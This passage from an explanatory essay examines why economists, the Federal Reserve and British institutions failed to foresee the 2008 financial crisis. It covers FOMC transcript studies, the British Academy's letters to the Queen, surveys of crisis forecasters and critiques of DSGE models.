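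The danger also begins abruptly. Suppose a fire sale always brings in 95/110, or about 86 per cent, of the normal price. A run is then possible only if the assets are worth less than about 116. Gertler and Kiyotaki assume that the probability of a run is proportional to what creditors would lose in one. If the assets are worth 110, creditors would lose 5, and at 105 they would lose about 9, so a further fall of less than 5 per cent nearly doubles the probability. A straight-line approximation around the starting value of 120 would never show a run, because the probability there is zero and stays zero for small changes.

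The numbers are invented. The 2015 model came too late to help anyone in 2007, but Diamond and Dybvig had published the classic theory of bank runs in 1983. Even in 2018, Christiano and colleagues thought that DSGE models of financial crises were "still in their infancy". For example, they doubted the assumption that people know the probability of an event that happens two or three times a century.

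They also point out that most academics, regulators and people in the markets had not realised how large the shadow banking system had become. Even an economist with a perfect theory of runs would have needed to know that some institutions were exposed to them. The Federal Reserve was better placed than almost anyone to find out, because it had about 500 economists and about 2,500 staff supervising banks.

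### What Federal Reserve officials discussed

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets the Fed's interest rates. It meets eight times a year and publishes full transcripts after five years. *What Were They Thinking?* (Golub, Kaya and Reay, 2015) used these transcripts to find out how much attention officials had paid to the risks behind the crisis. The study counted keywords in every meeting from 2003 to 2007, searched the Fed's other publications, and examined the transcripts of several meetings closely.

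Words related to inflation usually appeared hundreds of times in a Fed meeting. Subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) and the securities and insurance contracts built on them rarely came up until 2007. The Fed also published little about them. It produced 1,200 or more documents a year, but only two to four a year touched on subprime loans or mortgage securities from 2002 to 2004, and about five to seven a year did in 2005 and 2006. In 2007, more than 40 discussed subprime lending.

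A committee that sets interest rates naturally talks more about inflation than about mortgage securities, so the counts alone don't prove neglect. The discussions at its meetings are better evidence. In June 2005 the committee heard five staff reports on housing. One economist warned that houses might be overvalued by as much as 20 per cent, while another thought solid fundamentals could explain the prices. Susan Bies, a member of the Fed's board, pointed out that banks were selling risky loans on to investors, which made it hard for supervisors to object. She said of the Fed's record on such practices, "we haven't done a sterling job".

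Another official said his supervision staff considered the Florida property market "an accident waiting to happen". But the president of the Chicago Fed found the staff's information "comforting", and by the end of the second day Bies was "not overly concerned" because banks had record profits and plenty of capital.

By December 2006 the housing market was weakening, and Bies warned that many mortgage securities were riskier than investors had thought. The committee's prevailing view was that housing and car-making were weak and everything else was strong. Bernanke remarked that the weak part was about 15 per cent of the economy. That is a sensible way to estimate how much less builders will spend, but it is a poor guide to a banking crisis because it counts houses only as something people build and buy, and ignores their use as collateral for debts throughout the financial system.

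The committee had also seen a smaller crisis of the same kind. In September 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, and the Fed arranged for a group of banks to rescue it. A Fed official told the committee that the fund's leverage outside its balance sheet was 100 to 1 or 200 to 1, and that he didn't know how to calculate it. Laurence Meyer, a board member, complained that reporters had known more about the fund than he did and called the episode important to study. The committee mentioned the episode twice from 1999 to 2006, both times in passing. Golub and colleagues found mentions of it in only 12 of 14,253 Fed documents published between 1998 and 2008.

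This record weakens the excuse that nobody had seen anything like the crisis before. Officials had watched the 1998 episode, even though it did so little harm to output that it left almost no trace in the data used to estimate the models.

### Macroeconomics as a way of seeing

*Seeing Like the Fed* (Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz, 2017) argues that Federal Reserve officials had the facts but could not connect them. In its account, the FOMC made sense of the economy mainly through macroeconomic theory, which did not link foreclosures to mortgage securities and from there to the whole economy. Officials also tended to describe worrying news in positive terms or treat it as a minor exception.

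The three sociologists tested this idea in an earlier version of the work, *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*. They applied topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to the transcripts from 2000 to 2008. This let them measure how much of each meeting went to each subject. Macroeconomic subjects dominated throughout. Elements of the crisis, such as housing and mortgage-backed securities, appeared as separate topics that officials never connected. A close reading gave the same result, and showed that officials had surprisingly little idea of how serious the situation was even after Lehman Brothers failed.

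Golub and colleagues seem at first to disagree. They found that officials rarely mentioned academic theories and were pragmatic and willing to argue about the data. Many critics blame the crisis on the efficient markets hypothesis, the theory that asset prices already reflect all available information, but nobody mentioned it at an FOMC meeting between 1996 and 2007.

But a theory could influence officials without their naming it, because it shaped the staff forecast they discussed at each meeting. The staff based this forecast, known as the Greenbook, partly on a large model in which house prices affected the economy mainly by making consumers feel richer or poorer. In January 2006, only 3 of the 51 pages in the part of the Greenbook containing the summary and forecast covered finance. From 2005 to 2007, more than 60 per cent of the committee's references to the Greenbook were supportive.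 In September 2007 the Fed's research director, David Stockton, told the committee that much of what had happened in financial markets "doesn't even directly feed into our models".

Neither study can fully separate the influence of macroeconomic theory from the influence of the committee's job. People who meet to set an interest rate would probably talk mostly about inflation and growth whatever their training. Neither study compares the committee with a central bank that had the same task but a different intellectual tradition, which would be stronger evidence.

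### Supervisors and rate-setters

At the Fed, one group set interest rates and another supervised banks. According to Golub and colleagues, between 1996 and 2007 senior staff from the supervision division attended only the FOMC discussions of Long-Term Capital Management and of housing in 2005, and those at the last two meetings of 2007. Members mentioned the division just eight times in those years. The researchers' shorter account for VoxEU quotes Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Fed, who suggested in March 2008, the month Bear Stearns collapsed, that supervisors might come to FOMC meetings so that each side could learn from the other.

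The format of the meetings made it harder to pursue a worry. Members spoke in turn for about five minutes each, and the chairman wanted the committee to agree. In 2005, after Bies raised questions about the new markets in mortgage securities, Alan Greenspan spoke next and suggested a coffee break.

Still, supervisors attended the most thorough discussion of housing before the crisis, in June 2005, and the members left reassured. Many supervisors had also missed the growth of shadow banking, much of which lay outside the Fed's authority. More contact between the two groups would have brought in more information, such as the warning about Florida, but somebody would still have had to work out what that information meant for the banking system.

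Officials also had a reason not to try very hard. Greenspan and Bernanke both believed that a central bank can't reliably identify a bubble in advance and should instead limit the damage after it bursts. The Fed had done this with apparent success after technology shares fell in 2001. But investors had not financed those shares with layers of short-term debt, so the episode was a poor test of the policy. Much like the modellers, officials mistakenly drew a general lesson from a mild case.

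### How much does each explanation account for?

Limited computing power is the weakest explanation. It prevented economists from estimating large models with runs and other sharp changes, but it didn't stop them from using the financial accelerator, as Christensen and Dib showed. A supervisor who had the figures could also have worked out on paper that assets that would fetch 95 don't cover debts of 100.

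The calm data best explain why the forecasting models left out the financial system. Modellers tested financial frictions against the evidence they considered relevant and found small effects, a reasonable conclusion from a sample that was too narrow. But the calm data can't explain why officials who had lived through 1998 hardly spoke of it again. Their habit of treating housing as one sector among many seems to explain that better than their separation from supervisors, since the habit persisted even when supervisors attended.

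## How did the British Academy answer the Queen?

Queen Elizabeth II opened a new building at the London School of Economics (LSE) on 5 November 2008, seven weeks after Lehman Brothers failed. Luis Garicano, a professor there, showed her a display about the credit crunch, and she asked why nobody had seen it coming. Her exact words are uncertain because, as the columnist Indira Rajaraman points out, the exchange was not televised. In one version she asked, "Why did nobody notice it?"

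Garicano replied that at every stage someone had relied on somebody else, and that everyone had thought they were doing the right thing. Times Higher Education quoted a Daily Mail columnist who found this "thoroughly inadequate". By the following July Garicano was putting more weight on pay, saying that people had followed their incentives and that employers had often paid them to do things that harmed society. Moran writes in *The Fall and Rise of the Expert* that the press praised the Queen for voicing the public's feeling that financial experts were to blame along with greedy bankers.

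### The forum of June 2009

On 17 June 2009 the British Academy, Britain's national body for the humanities and social sciences, held a lunchtime forum on the Queen's question. It hoped to lay the basis for an "unofficial command paper". A command paper is a document that the government presents to Parliament.

Thirty-three people took part, including academics, journalists, politicians, and economists from Goldman Sachs and HSBC. Seven held posts in the institutions whose foresight was in doubt: the head of the Treasury, Nicholas Macpherson; the head of the civil service, Gus O'Donnell; a deputy governor of the Bank of England, Paul Tucker; two members of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates; a director of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then supervised banks; and an official from the business department.

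Tim Besley, an LSE economist and one of the two committee members, convened the forum with Peter Hennessy, a historian of British government. They summarised it in a letter to the Queen dated 22 July 2009.

### The argument of the first letter

Besley and Hennessy (2009), in *The Global Financial Crisis*, accepted that many people had foreseen a crisis, but wrote that nobody had foreseen its exact form, when it would start or how fierce it would be. Among other warnings, they cited repeated ones from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, that markets did not seem to be pricing risk properly. The Bank of England had published similar concerns in its twice-yearly reports on financial stability.

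The British Academy gave several reasons why these warnings had so little effect. Most people believed banks knew what they were doing. One large British bank reputedly employed 4,000 risk managers, but risk managers generally studied one loan, product or part of the business at a time. Households had cheap credit, bankers had large bonuses and the government had high tax revenues, so few people wanted the boom to end. Politicians of all parties favoured light regulation. Low inflation gave no sign of trouble, and most policymakers thought they could repair the damage after a bubble burst.

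The letter's main claim was that everyone seemed to be doing their own job properly, and often well by the usual measures, but no single authority was in charge of the whole. Each risk may have been small, but the risk to the system was vast. Besley and Hennessy called this mainly "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people".

The Academy was right to emphasize risks to the system as a whole. In the earlier example of a run on shadow banks, a risk manager who looked only at her own firm would have found nothing wrong.

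The claim that everyone did their own job properly is harder to accept, because Besley and Hennessy themselves accused a generation of bankers of deceiving themselves and suggested that company directors could not competently scrutinise their own firms' risks, which is part of a director's job. Yet their letter blamed no specific person or public body, and it credited the Monetary Policy Committee, of which Besley was a member, with helping to deliver an unprecedented period of low and stable inflation. Besley told the press that the group had not been in "finger-wagging mode" and that the causes were too complicated to pin on one person or institution, according to NDTV's *We failed to foresee recession* (2009).

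Besley and Hennessy gave economists' models one sentence in their three-page letter. They wrote that financial and economic models had encouraged complacency because they were good at predicting small, short-term risks, and that few could show what would happen when things went badly wrong. This may overstate how well the economic models predicted small risks, since Edge and Gürkaynak found that their ordinary forecasts were also poor. Besley and Hennessy did not ask why the models left out banks, or why central banks had relied on them anyway.

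### The rival letters

The letter was reported around the world, and several groups wrote to the Queen with their own answers. The economist Thomas Palley replied within a week with *A Better Letter to the Queen* (2009). He blamed the sociology of the profession, which he called arrogant, narrow and closed-minded. He wrote that economists had to accept the dominant view or face exclusion, and that central bankers shared that view when they treated inflation targets as sufficient and resisted regulation. He also listed three articles from 2006 that had predicted trouble.

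There is some evidence of exclusion. Dirk Bezemer, an economist at the University of Groningen, surveyed people who had predicted the crisis. He wrote that many of them used an approach that was not taught in courses on money and banking or published in the hundred leading economics journals. But Bezemer favoured that approach, and journals can reject work for being weak as well as for being unwelcome. Some of the people who gave warnings were also insiders. Robert Shiller was a professor at Yale, and Nouriel Roubini was a professor at New York University who had advised the US Treasury.

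On 10 August ten economists sent a longer letter, drafted by Geoffrey Hodgson of the University of Hertfordshire (Hodgson 2009, *Letter to the Queen*). They agreed with much of the Academy's account but objected that the Academy had found no fault with how economists are trained. They cited a commission of the American Economic Association, which in 1991 had feared that graduate programmes were producing "idiot savants skilled in technique but innocent of real economic issues". They thought little had changed since. In their view, leading departments taught mathematical technique and left out psychology, philosophy and economic history, so their graduates were bad at the kind of judgement that comes from knowing how earlier crises unfolded. The signatories wanted economists to use a wider range of models and pay more attention to warnings that nobody could put into numbers.

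The Academy's forum heard a plea for universities to teach more economic history. The introduction to Besley and Hennessy's printed letter mentions this plea, but the letter itself does not. Robert Barro's use of past depressions at the New York Fed suggests that such history is worth teaching. But Barro was a highly mathematical economist at a leading department, so technical training does not stop people from using history. The ten signatories also claimed only to have warned about the state of their profession. A claim to have warned about the crisis would have been better evidence that a broader education helps.

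A third reply, published by the website Resilience, had 23 signatories, mostly environmentalists, academics and campaigners. They argued that a binge on debt had gone together with a binge on energy, and that the Academy had ignored climate change, the limits to growth and the coming peak in oil production. They wanted any new system for spotting threats to focus mainly on these subjects. Their letter also shows how hard it is to choose which warnings to heed. It cited companies that expected the supply of cheap, easily available oil to peak by 2013, gravely endangering the economy, as well as a warning of an oil crisis in 2010. But the oil price more than halved between the middle of 2014 and early 2015.

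### A task nobody wanted

Besley and Hennessy ended their letter by promising that the Academy would consider how the Treasury, the Cabinet Office, the business department, the Bank of England and the FSA might develop a shared horizon-scanning capacity, so that the Queen would never need to ask her question again. Unlike a forecast, which estimates the most likely path, horizon-scanning is an organised search for possible breaks with the past. The Queen's private secretary replied within eight days that the Queen was interested.

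The Academy held a second forum on 15 December 2009. About half of the 22 participants worked in government, including at the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers. The Academy's list includes nobody then working for the Bank of England or the FSA, although the new system was partly meant for them.

Besley and Hennessy (2010), in *Financial and Economic Horizon-scanning*, reported the results to the Queen on 8 February 2010. This second letter is less well known than the first and much blunter. It revealed that the Treasury, the Bank and the FSA had run a joint Standing Committee whose purpose, in one participant's words, was "to spot risk coming down the track and act upon it", but that the committee had failed to do so. The FSA had spent much of the decade on how firms treated their customers, the Bank had cut back its work on financial stability, and the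 Treasury, which was ultimately responsible for putting everything together, had also missed the risks.

This undermines the first letter's main claim. No British body could control global flows of savings, but three had jointly taken on the job of watching for dangers to the financial system, and one of them was responsible for the overall picture. If the Bank had cut back the staff who did part of its own job, it is also hard to say that it was doing that job properly. The presence of officials at the forums does not seem to have prevented all candour. Macpherson attended both and, according to a caption in the printed letter by Besley and Hennessy, gave a frank critique on the record at the second.

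Other parts of government had issued warnings. In 2003 a Ministry of Defence research centre predicted that economic shocks would become more severe and spread more easily between countries. This was correct but too general to act on. A 2006 paper from the government's Horizon-Scanning Centre was more specific. It discussed how securitisation (turning loans into tradable securities) and derivatives had grown so fast that regulators were struggling to keep up. In 2005 the Standing Committee had rehearsed a bank failure. The exercise showed that Britain needed better legislation for dealing with failed banks, but ministers and officials did not treat it as a priority, and none was passed before the crisis.

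Part of the problem was that nobody combined the warnings or acted on them, and the forum found several obstacles. Some ministers thought the exercises too gloomy or the dangers too remote. Officials feared leaks, because news that the government was worried about a bank could start a run on that bank. For that reason the Bank of England did not let its monthly World Risk Briefing leave the building. Some participants wanted a new unit to collect information from every department. Others thought a change of culture mattered more, and one suggestion was to limit time in a responsible post to eight years.

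The forum also discussed a regular summary that would draw on all the horizon-scanning in government. Participants were reluctant to endorse it, and nobody volunteered to lead the work, personally or on behalf of an institution. Besley and Hennessy then wrote that if the Queen asked the Cabinet Office for a monthly summary of economic and financial risks, "it could hardly be refused". They compared this summary to the Red Book, an intelligence digest that she had received every week from 1952 until officials dropped it in 2008.

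No public record shows that the Queen made the request or that the Cabinet Office produced the summary, though a confidential document might have left no public trace. Later evidence suggests that the wider problem persisted. The Cabinet Office eventually set up a horizon-scanning hub, and an inquiry into government horizon scanning ran from July 2013 to July 2014, according to UK Parliament's *Government Horizon Scanning*. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee found that the hub worked separately from an older foresight unit elsewhere in government, and that people used terms such as "horizon scanning" loosely, *Science Policy UK* reported.

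The Bank of England's internal evaluators spoke to more than 75 staff for the *IEO evaluation of horizon scanning* (2025). They found that the Bank still had no single definition of horizon-scanning and no policy covering the whole institution. Each area decided for itself whether to do it, and their efforts were not always connected. The evaluation did not cover routine risk monitoring, such as watching for trouble at lenders. The evaluators recommended better coordination between areas, much as the Academy's second forum had recommended for the government 15 years earlier.

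### What the Bank told the Queen

The Queen visited the Bank of England on 13 December 2012 (Bank of England, *Royal Visit*, 2012), where Sujit Kapadia, an economist at the Bank, answered the question she had asked in 2008. Fox News' *Queen Elizabeth II tours Bank of England* reported his three reasons: financial crises, like earthquakes, are rare and hard to predict; stability had made people complacent about regulation; and people had not realised how interconnected the financial system had become. He also said people had thought markets were efficient, according to City A.M.'s *Right Royal criticism of city regulation*. The Queen asked whether they had got "a bit…lax", and Prince Philip told the staff, "Don't do it again".

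Kapadia's answer was much like the Academy's, except that he mentioned the theory of efficient markets. Prospect's *They still don't get it* (2012) called this remark an indictment of economics and complained that no newspaper had noticed it. The article overstated its case when it claimed that economic theory denied that crashes could happen, because the theory of bank runs was decades old. It made a better point when it noted that engineers cannot predict when an earthquake will come, so they design buildings to withstand one. Regulators are similarly at fault if they leave banks unprepared for a crisis, even though forecasters can be excused for missing its date.

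### Did many people foresee it?

Glenn Stevens, governor of Australia's central bank, said in December 2008, "I do not know anyone who predicted this course of events." The Academy wrote that many had foreseen the crisis, though not its form or timing. *No One Saw This Coming* (Bezemer, 2009), dated the day before the Academy's first forum, was the most careful early attempt to check whether anyone had predicted the crisis.

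Bezemer knew that, with enough commentators, somebody will have predicted almost anything by chance, and that people remember the correct guesses and forget the rest. He therefore included only analysts who had explained their reasoning, made the prediction themselves in public, and given some idea of when it would happen. They also had to have predicted a recession as well as a fall in property prices, and explained how the two were linked.

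Twelve people qualified, including professors, investors, newsletter writers and a graduate student. None attended either of the Academy's forums. Bezemer argued that they all thought in terms of accounts, following debts and assets from one balance sheet to another, which the official models did not do.

Households' spending can fall even while their debts are still growing. Suppose they earn 100 a year and borrow another 10, so they spend 110. If they borrow only 6 the next year, their spending falls to 106. Wynne Godley, a British economist at the Levy Economics Institute in New York State, used this kind of reasoning with a colleague in 2006 to predict that even a small slowdown in household borrowing would bring a long period of weak growth before 2010.

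Some of the twelve forecasts in the survey look better than others when set against events:

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kurt Richebächer, newsletter writer | September 2001: the US housing bubble will burst and cause a deep recession | The recession began in December 2007 |
| Jakob Madsen, professor in Copenhagen | 2003: the worst recession since the Second World War is coming | Denmark grew by 3.3% in 2006 and shrank by 1.1% in 2008 |
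| Fred Harrison, British commentator | British property will turn at the end of 2007 or early in 2008 | Prices began to fall in November 2007 |
| Dean Baker, Washington economist | November 2006: US output will fall by 0.7% in 2007 | It grew by about 2% |
| Steve Keen, Australian economist | December 2006: Australia may already be in recession | Australia avoided a recession |
| Godley and colleagues | April 2007: US growth will slow almost to zero by 2008, then recover | Output fell by 3.3% over 2008 |

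Harrison's forecast counts against the Academy's claim that nobody foresaw the timing, at least for British house prices. He based it on an 18-year cycle in land values and also correctly predicted that prices would first rise by more than 10 per cent a year. Godley's group made a much more accurate forecast than the New York Fed's staff did six months later, but it too failed to predict how severe the recession would be. Bezemer counted Keen's forecast as correct because official forecasts in the spring of 2009 showed Australia's output falling that year. Australia then avoided two successive quarters of decline, so Keen's forecast was a false alarm.

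Bezemer also excluded two of the best warnings because they did not say when trouble would come. Raghuram Rajan, an economist at the University of Chicago, told a Federal Reserve conference in 2005 that deregulated markets gave people in finance dangerous incentives. Claudio Borio of the BIS wrote in 2004 that the growth of markets in tradable securities might make it more likely, not less, that institutions would suddenly be unable to raise cash. That is close to what happened to the shadow banks. None of the passages Bezemer quotes from the twelve describes lenders refusing to renew short-term loans, the mechanism that turned falling house prices into a panic. This broadly supports the Academy, because the people who gave a date mostly missed the mechanism, and Borio came closest to it without giving a date.

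### The missing false alarms

City A.M.'s *Ignore the cranks* argued that cranks say so many things that one of them is bound to be right eventually. Suppose 500 economists and investment writers publish their views, and in any two-year period one in 40 predicts a recession led by housing, for reasons unrelated to whether one is coming. When such a recession arrives, a researcher will find 12 or 13 people who predicted it by luck.

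Bezemer argued that lucky guesses would have little theory in common, whereas his twelve shared a concern with debt and asset prices. But his conditions for including them partly guaranteed this, because anyone who predicts that falling house prices will cause a recession, and explains how, is very likely to mention mortgages, debt and household wealth. Beyond that, the twelve were a mixed group. Harrison relied on his land cycle, while Richebächer and the stockbroker Peter Schiff belonged to the Austrian school, which stresses saving and distrusts easy credit. Godley had an explicit model of the economy's accounts, and his record is the best evidence for Bezemer's thesis, though it is only one record.

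A fair test would collect every recession forecast made with these methods, in many countries and over several decades, and would include the booms that ended quietly. Bezemer instead started from the crisis and worked backwards, so nobody can tell from his survey how many false alarms it left out. The early warnings on his own list suggest there were many. A reader who took Richebächer to mean a recession within two years would have been misled in 2001, and again every year up to 2005 if Richebächer had kept repeating the forecast.

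Even five false alarms for each real one might be acceptable, depending on how people respond to them. Regulators could have asked shadow banks how much short-term debt they owed, which would have cost little even if Richebächer had been wrong for another ten years. But raising interest rates in 2001 to prevent a housing boom would have put people out of work straight away.

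## What did critics say was wrong with DSGE models, and what was the reply?

The British Academy's first letter to the Queen mentioned economists' models in only one sentence, but a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on them. Economists were already arguing about DSGE models by then, and still were in 2021. Some critics wanted modellers to add what was missing, while others wanted economists to stop building on these models altogether.

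### The House hearing

On 20 July 2010, the subcommittee held its third hearing on economic and financial models since the crisis. According to the hearing's charter, *Building a Science of Economics for the Real World* (House Committee on Science and Technology, 2010), members wanted to know why economists had not given better advice and whether the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of economics, should pay for other kinds of research.

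Five professors testified. Robert Solow of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had won a Nobel prize for his theory of economic growth. In *Prepared Statement*, Solow (2010) called himself a traditional mainstream economist who saw no need to overturn the subject, but he said DSGE models failed the "smell test". Sidney Winter came from the Wharton business school, and Scott Page of the University of Michigan spoke about complex systems. David Colander of Middlebury College, who studies the economics profession, blamed its incentives. V. V. Chari of the University of Minnesota, who also worked at the Minneapolis Fed, defended the models.

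New Monetarism's *Solow in Grumpy Old Man Mode* (2010), a blog post by a supporter of DSGE models, called the panel "4 quacks and Chari". The panel was lopsided, but "quack" doesn't fit Solow, since DSGE modellers build on his growth theory.

The committee's press release, *Variety of Economic Models Needed, Members Hear* (2010), reported that the witnesses agreed several different models might predict better than one. This hardly fits Chari's written evidence, *Testimony before the Committee on Science and Technology* (2010), in which he wanted economists to improve their models within the method they already shared. He also wanted more money and called the NSF's $27 million budget for economics "pitiful".

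Little seems to have come of the hearing. The committee's list of bills, *Legislative Activity of the Science and Technology Committee, 111th Congress*, contains none on economic modelling. The House had passed the committee's main science funding bill in May, before the hearing. Republicans took control of the House in January 2011, and the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Committee 1st Semiannual Activities Report* stressed competitiveness, domestic energy and spending cuts. The NSF could have changed how it funded economics without a new law, but the list gives no sign that Congress pushed it to.

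### Missing banks and missing defaults

Many critics said that the models left out finance. Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate at Columbia University, objected that they had no limits on credit. He pointed out in *Where Modern Macroeconomics Went Wrong* that banks could not get funds in the crisis, so a model in which everyone can borrow at the going interest rate misses what happened.

Christiano and colleagues replied that pre-crisis DSGE models did include financial frictions. Besides the financial accelerator, they cited a 2003 model with a banking sector and debts fixed in dollars, so an unexpected fall in prices made the debts harder to repay. They also cited a 2005 model by Matteo Iacoviello that tied loans to the value of houses. Chari told Congress that Ben Bernanke had spent his academic career putting financial frictions into such models, and that it was "simply laughable" to say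 the models contained no financial crises.

The models handled default less well. In the financial accelerator, some firms go bankrupt, and lenders charge all firms a premium to cover the losses. In Kiyotaki and Moore's model, nobody defaults, because lenders never lend more than the collateral will fetch. Neither model contains a bank that can fail. Kocherlakota conceded in his May 2010 Minneapolis Fed essay that even models with financial frictions treated banks crudely and usually let people trade only one or two assets in a single market.

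Kocherlakota wrote that modellers had added sticky prices, financial frictions and job search one at a time, largely because models that combined them were too hard to compute. But the financial accelerator model had already combined the first two.

So economists did have models of finance, but the models central banks relied on in 2007 mostly left it out. Chari also conceded to Congress that economists had no satisfactory model for judging the financial regulation it had just passed.

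### One household for the whole economy

The standard models have one representative household, which stands for everyone. Solow described it as a "worker-owner-consumer-everything-else" that plans carefully and lives forever. An economy with only one such household has no conflicts of interest or deception.

A model with one household also has no meaningful debt between households, because the same household would be both borrower and lender. Suppose prices fall unexpectedly, leaving borrowers worse off by 10 and lenders better off by 10. If borrowers cut their spending by 9 and lenders raise theirs by 1, total spending falls by 8. In the one-household model, the gain and the loss cancel and spending does not change.

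Assuming a single household also makes recessions look milder than they are. Kocherlakota noted that US output per person fell by about 4 per cent in the year to June 2009. If everyone shared the loss equally, each person would lose about two weeks' pay and earn what they had earned in 2006. But some people lost their jobs and perhaps half their income or more, while many others lost nothing. Kocherlakota concluded that insurance such as longer unemployment benefits is essential in a recession, a conclusion an economist could not reach using a model with one household.

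Chari replied by naming economists who had built models with many different households, some of them well before the crisis. But Kocherlakota knew of no central bank in 2010 that used a model in which differences between people or firms were prominent. As with finance, the models used for policy left out research that already existed.

Solow went further and claimed that the models left nothing for the government to do about a recession. He argued that an economy run by one rational planner is already doing the best it can, and that unemployment in the models can only be a choice. Chari replied that of about 440 papers at a conference in Montreal that month, about 50 dealt specifically with policy, and none of those found that the government should do nothing. Solow was wrong about New Keynesian models, in which the central bank can raise output by cutting its interest rate. He had a better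 case on unemployment. Chari pointed to a well-known model of job search, but the Smets–Wouters model counted only hours worked and had no unemployed people.

### Rational people and panics

Stiglitz argued that the standard models not only failed to predict the crisis but implied that one of that form and size "simply couldn't occur", because they assumed that people have rational expectations and that all shocks come from outside the economy. The House Committee on Science and Technology said in its charter that people in DSGE models are almost clairvoyant and never make mistakes. This was a caricature, since people with rational expectations can still be surprised.

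Rational expectations do not rule out panics either, since the creditors who run in Gertler and Kiyotaki's model are rational. The standard models excluded such panics because they allowed only one outcome for each set of shocks. Kocherlakota thought economists were handicapping themselves by studying only shocks to things like technology and tastes. He wanted them to study sudden changes in what people believe other people will do.

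Chari even argued that economists had assumed too little rationality. Research at Minnesota in the late 1970s had shown that if lenders expect the government to rescue a bank, they have little reason to charge it more for taking risks, so its shareholders want it to take more. Chari said colleagues had dismissed the argument because they doubted investors thought so far ahead. The argument may explain why banks took so much risk, but it can't fully explain the panic, because a creditor who is sure of a rescue has no reason to run.

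A different objection is that rational expectations assumes people know the true model of the economy, which nobody could know. Storm (2021) pointed out in *Cordon of Conformity* that economists themselves disagree about it. In early 2021, for example, Lawrence Summers and Paul Krugman publicly disputed whether a $1.9 trillion relief package was far too big. Chari had already answered that nothing in the method requires rational expectations, and that Thomas Sargent had built DSGE models in which people learn about the economy over time. That is a fair defence of the method, but Storm's objection still applies to the models that assumed rational expectations, as most did.

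### Shocks as labels

Fluctuations in a DSGE model start with shocks, which economists usually infer from whatever the rest of the model cannot explain. Suppose output falls by 2 per cent, and the fall in hours worked and machines used accounts for half a percentage point. The modeller records the other 1.5 points as a fall in technology, even if no technical knowledge has been lost.

Paul Romer, who later won a Nobel prize for work on economic growth, called such shocks "imaginary causal forces" in the abstract of *The Trouble With Macroeconomics* (2016), as quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*. Kocherlakota had made much the same criticism six years earlier, while at the Federal Reserve. He asked why everyone should suddenly want to work less in the last quarter of 2009, and what could have made technology worse throughout the economy in the 1930s.

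Estimated models make the problem harder to notice. Smets and Wouters used seven shocks to explain seven data series. With as many shocks as series, a modeller can normally find shocks that reproduce the data exactly, so an exact match to past data is no evidence that the shocks were real.

Romer complained that economists usually answered this charge with a slogan. One favourite was Milton Friedman's claim that more significant theories have more unrealistic assumptions, and another was that all models are false. Romer called this attitude "post-real" in a passage that Equitable Growth reprinted from the blogger Noah Smith in another *Must-Read*.

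Christiano and colleagues had a better answer, which was to test the labels against data the model had not used. Earlier work had attributed about half of the fluctuations in US output to changes in the technology for producing capital, such as machines and buildings. If so, share prices should fall in booms, because existing capital loses value when new capital becomes easier to produce. But share prices usually rise in booms. When Christiano and two co-authors included stock market and other financial data in a 2014 model, these changes in technology accounted for only 13 per cent of the fluctuations in output.

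They found instead that changes in the riskiness of individual firms accounted for 60 per cent. When firms become riskier, lenders charge them more and the firms buy less capital, so investment and share prices fall together, as they do in most recessions. This is an improvement because evidence could have contradicted the new label, as it had the old one. But the model doesn't explain why firms become riskier, which was much of what people wanted to know about 2008.

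Romer also argued that economists were no better at telling one cause from another than they had been in the early 1970s, and that their methods now hid the problem. A macroeconomist's summary on niepelt.ch, *The Trouble with Macroeconomics*, lists the practices Romer blamed, including the strong starting assumptions used in Bayesian estimates. Christiano and colleagues agreed that data on the whole economy often can't distinguish between DSGE models, but said that data on individual households and firms can.

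Anton Korinek, who sometimes uses DSGE models himself, noted in *Thoughts on DSGE Macroeconomics* (2015) that modellers typically assume people's working hours respond to pay about ten times as strongly as studies of individuals find, because they need this to reproduce the fall in employment in recessions. He concluded that this weakens the models' claim to escape the Lucas critique. A parameter adjusted to fit past data no longer measures people's preferences, and it may shift with policy just as the equations of the 1970s did.

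### When the average moves

David Hendry and Grayham Mizon, two British econometricians, made a more mathematical objection, which *Why they crashed too*, a Free exchange column in The Economist, explained for general readers. DSGE models allow for shocks but assume that the economy will keep fluctuating around the same averages. Hendry and Mizon call an unexpected change in an average a location shift. British unemployment, for example, fluctuated around 4 per cent from 1860 to 1914 but was far higher between the wars.

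Suppose unemployment has averaged 4 per cent for fifty years, and that each year it closes half of any gap between its current level and the average. It now stands at 4 per cent. Then the average jumps to 10 without anyone noticing. Unemployment rises to 7 per cent in the first year, 8.5 in the second and 9.25 in the third. One forecaster keeps using the old average, while another simply predicts that next year will be like this year:

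| Year | Actual unemployment | Forecast using the old average | Error | "Same as this year" forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 4.0% | 3.0 | 4.0% | 3.0 |
| 2 | 8.5% | 5.5% | 3.0 | 7.0% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 9.25% | 6.25% | 3.0 | 8.5% | 0.75 |

The first forecaster makes the same mistake every year because she always expects a recovery towards 4 per cent. Similarly, after Lehman Brothers failed, both the models and the professional forecasters predicted too soon that the worst was over.

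The shift also undermines the reasoning of the people inside a model. Under the law of iterated expectations, the forecast you expect to hold next year must equal the one you hold now, or you would change your forecast today. Modellers rely on this law to solve chains of expectations, such as the one for spending in the three-equation model. In the example, the forecast for year 2 is 4 per cent before the shift, but a year later someone who has learned of the new average forecasts 8.5 per cent. The law fails here because it requires both forecasts to use the same probabilities, and the shift has changed them.

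A defender could reply that any method that assumes a stable average fails in the same way, including most statistical ones. Forecasting that next year will be the same as this year also misses the first year of the shift, and it is less accurate in calm times. If average unemployment is 4 per cent and a temporary shock raises it to 7, this method predicts 7 for the next year when the best forecast is 5.5. So Hendry and Mizon's argument is correct, but it gives little reason to prefer another forecasting model over a DSGE model before a shift. It does give good reason to distrust policy advice that depends on people forecasting from old averages during a crisis.

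It also doesn't show that the 2008 crisis was unpredictable. A change that completely surprises someone who looks only at past averages can be much less surprising to a supervisor who can see how much short-term debt the shadow banks owe.

### Can anyone forecast a crisis?

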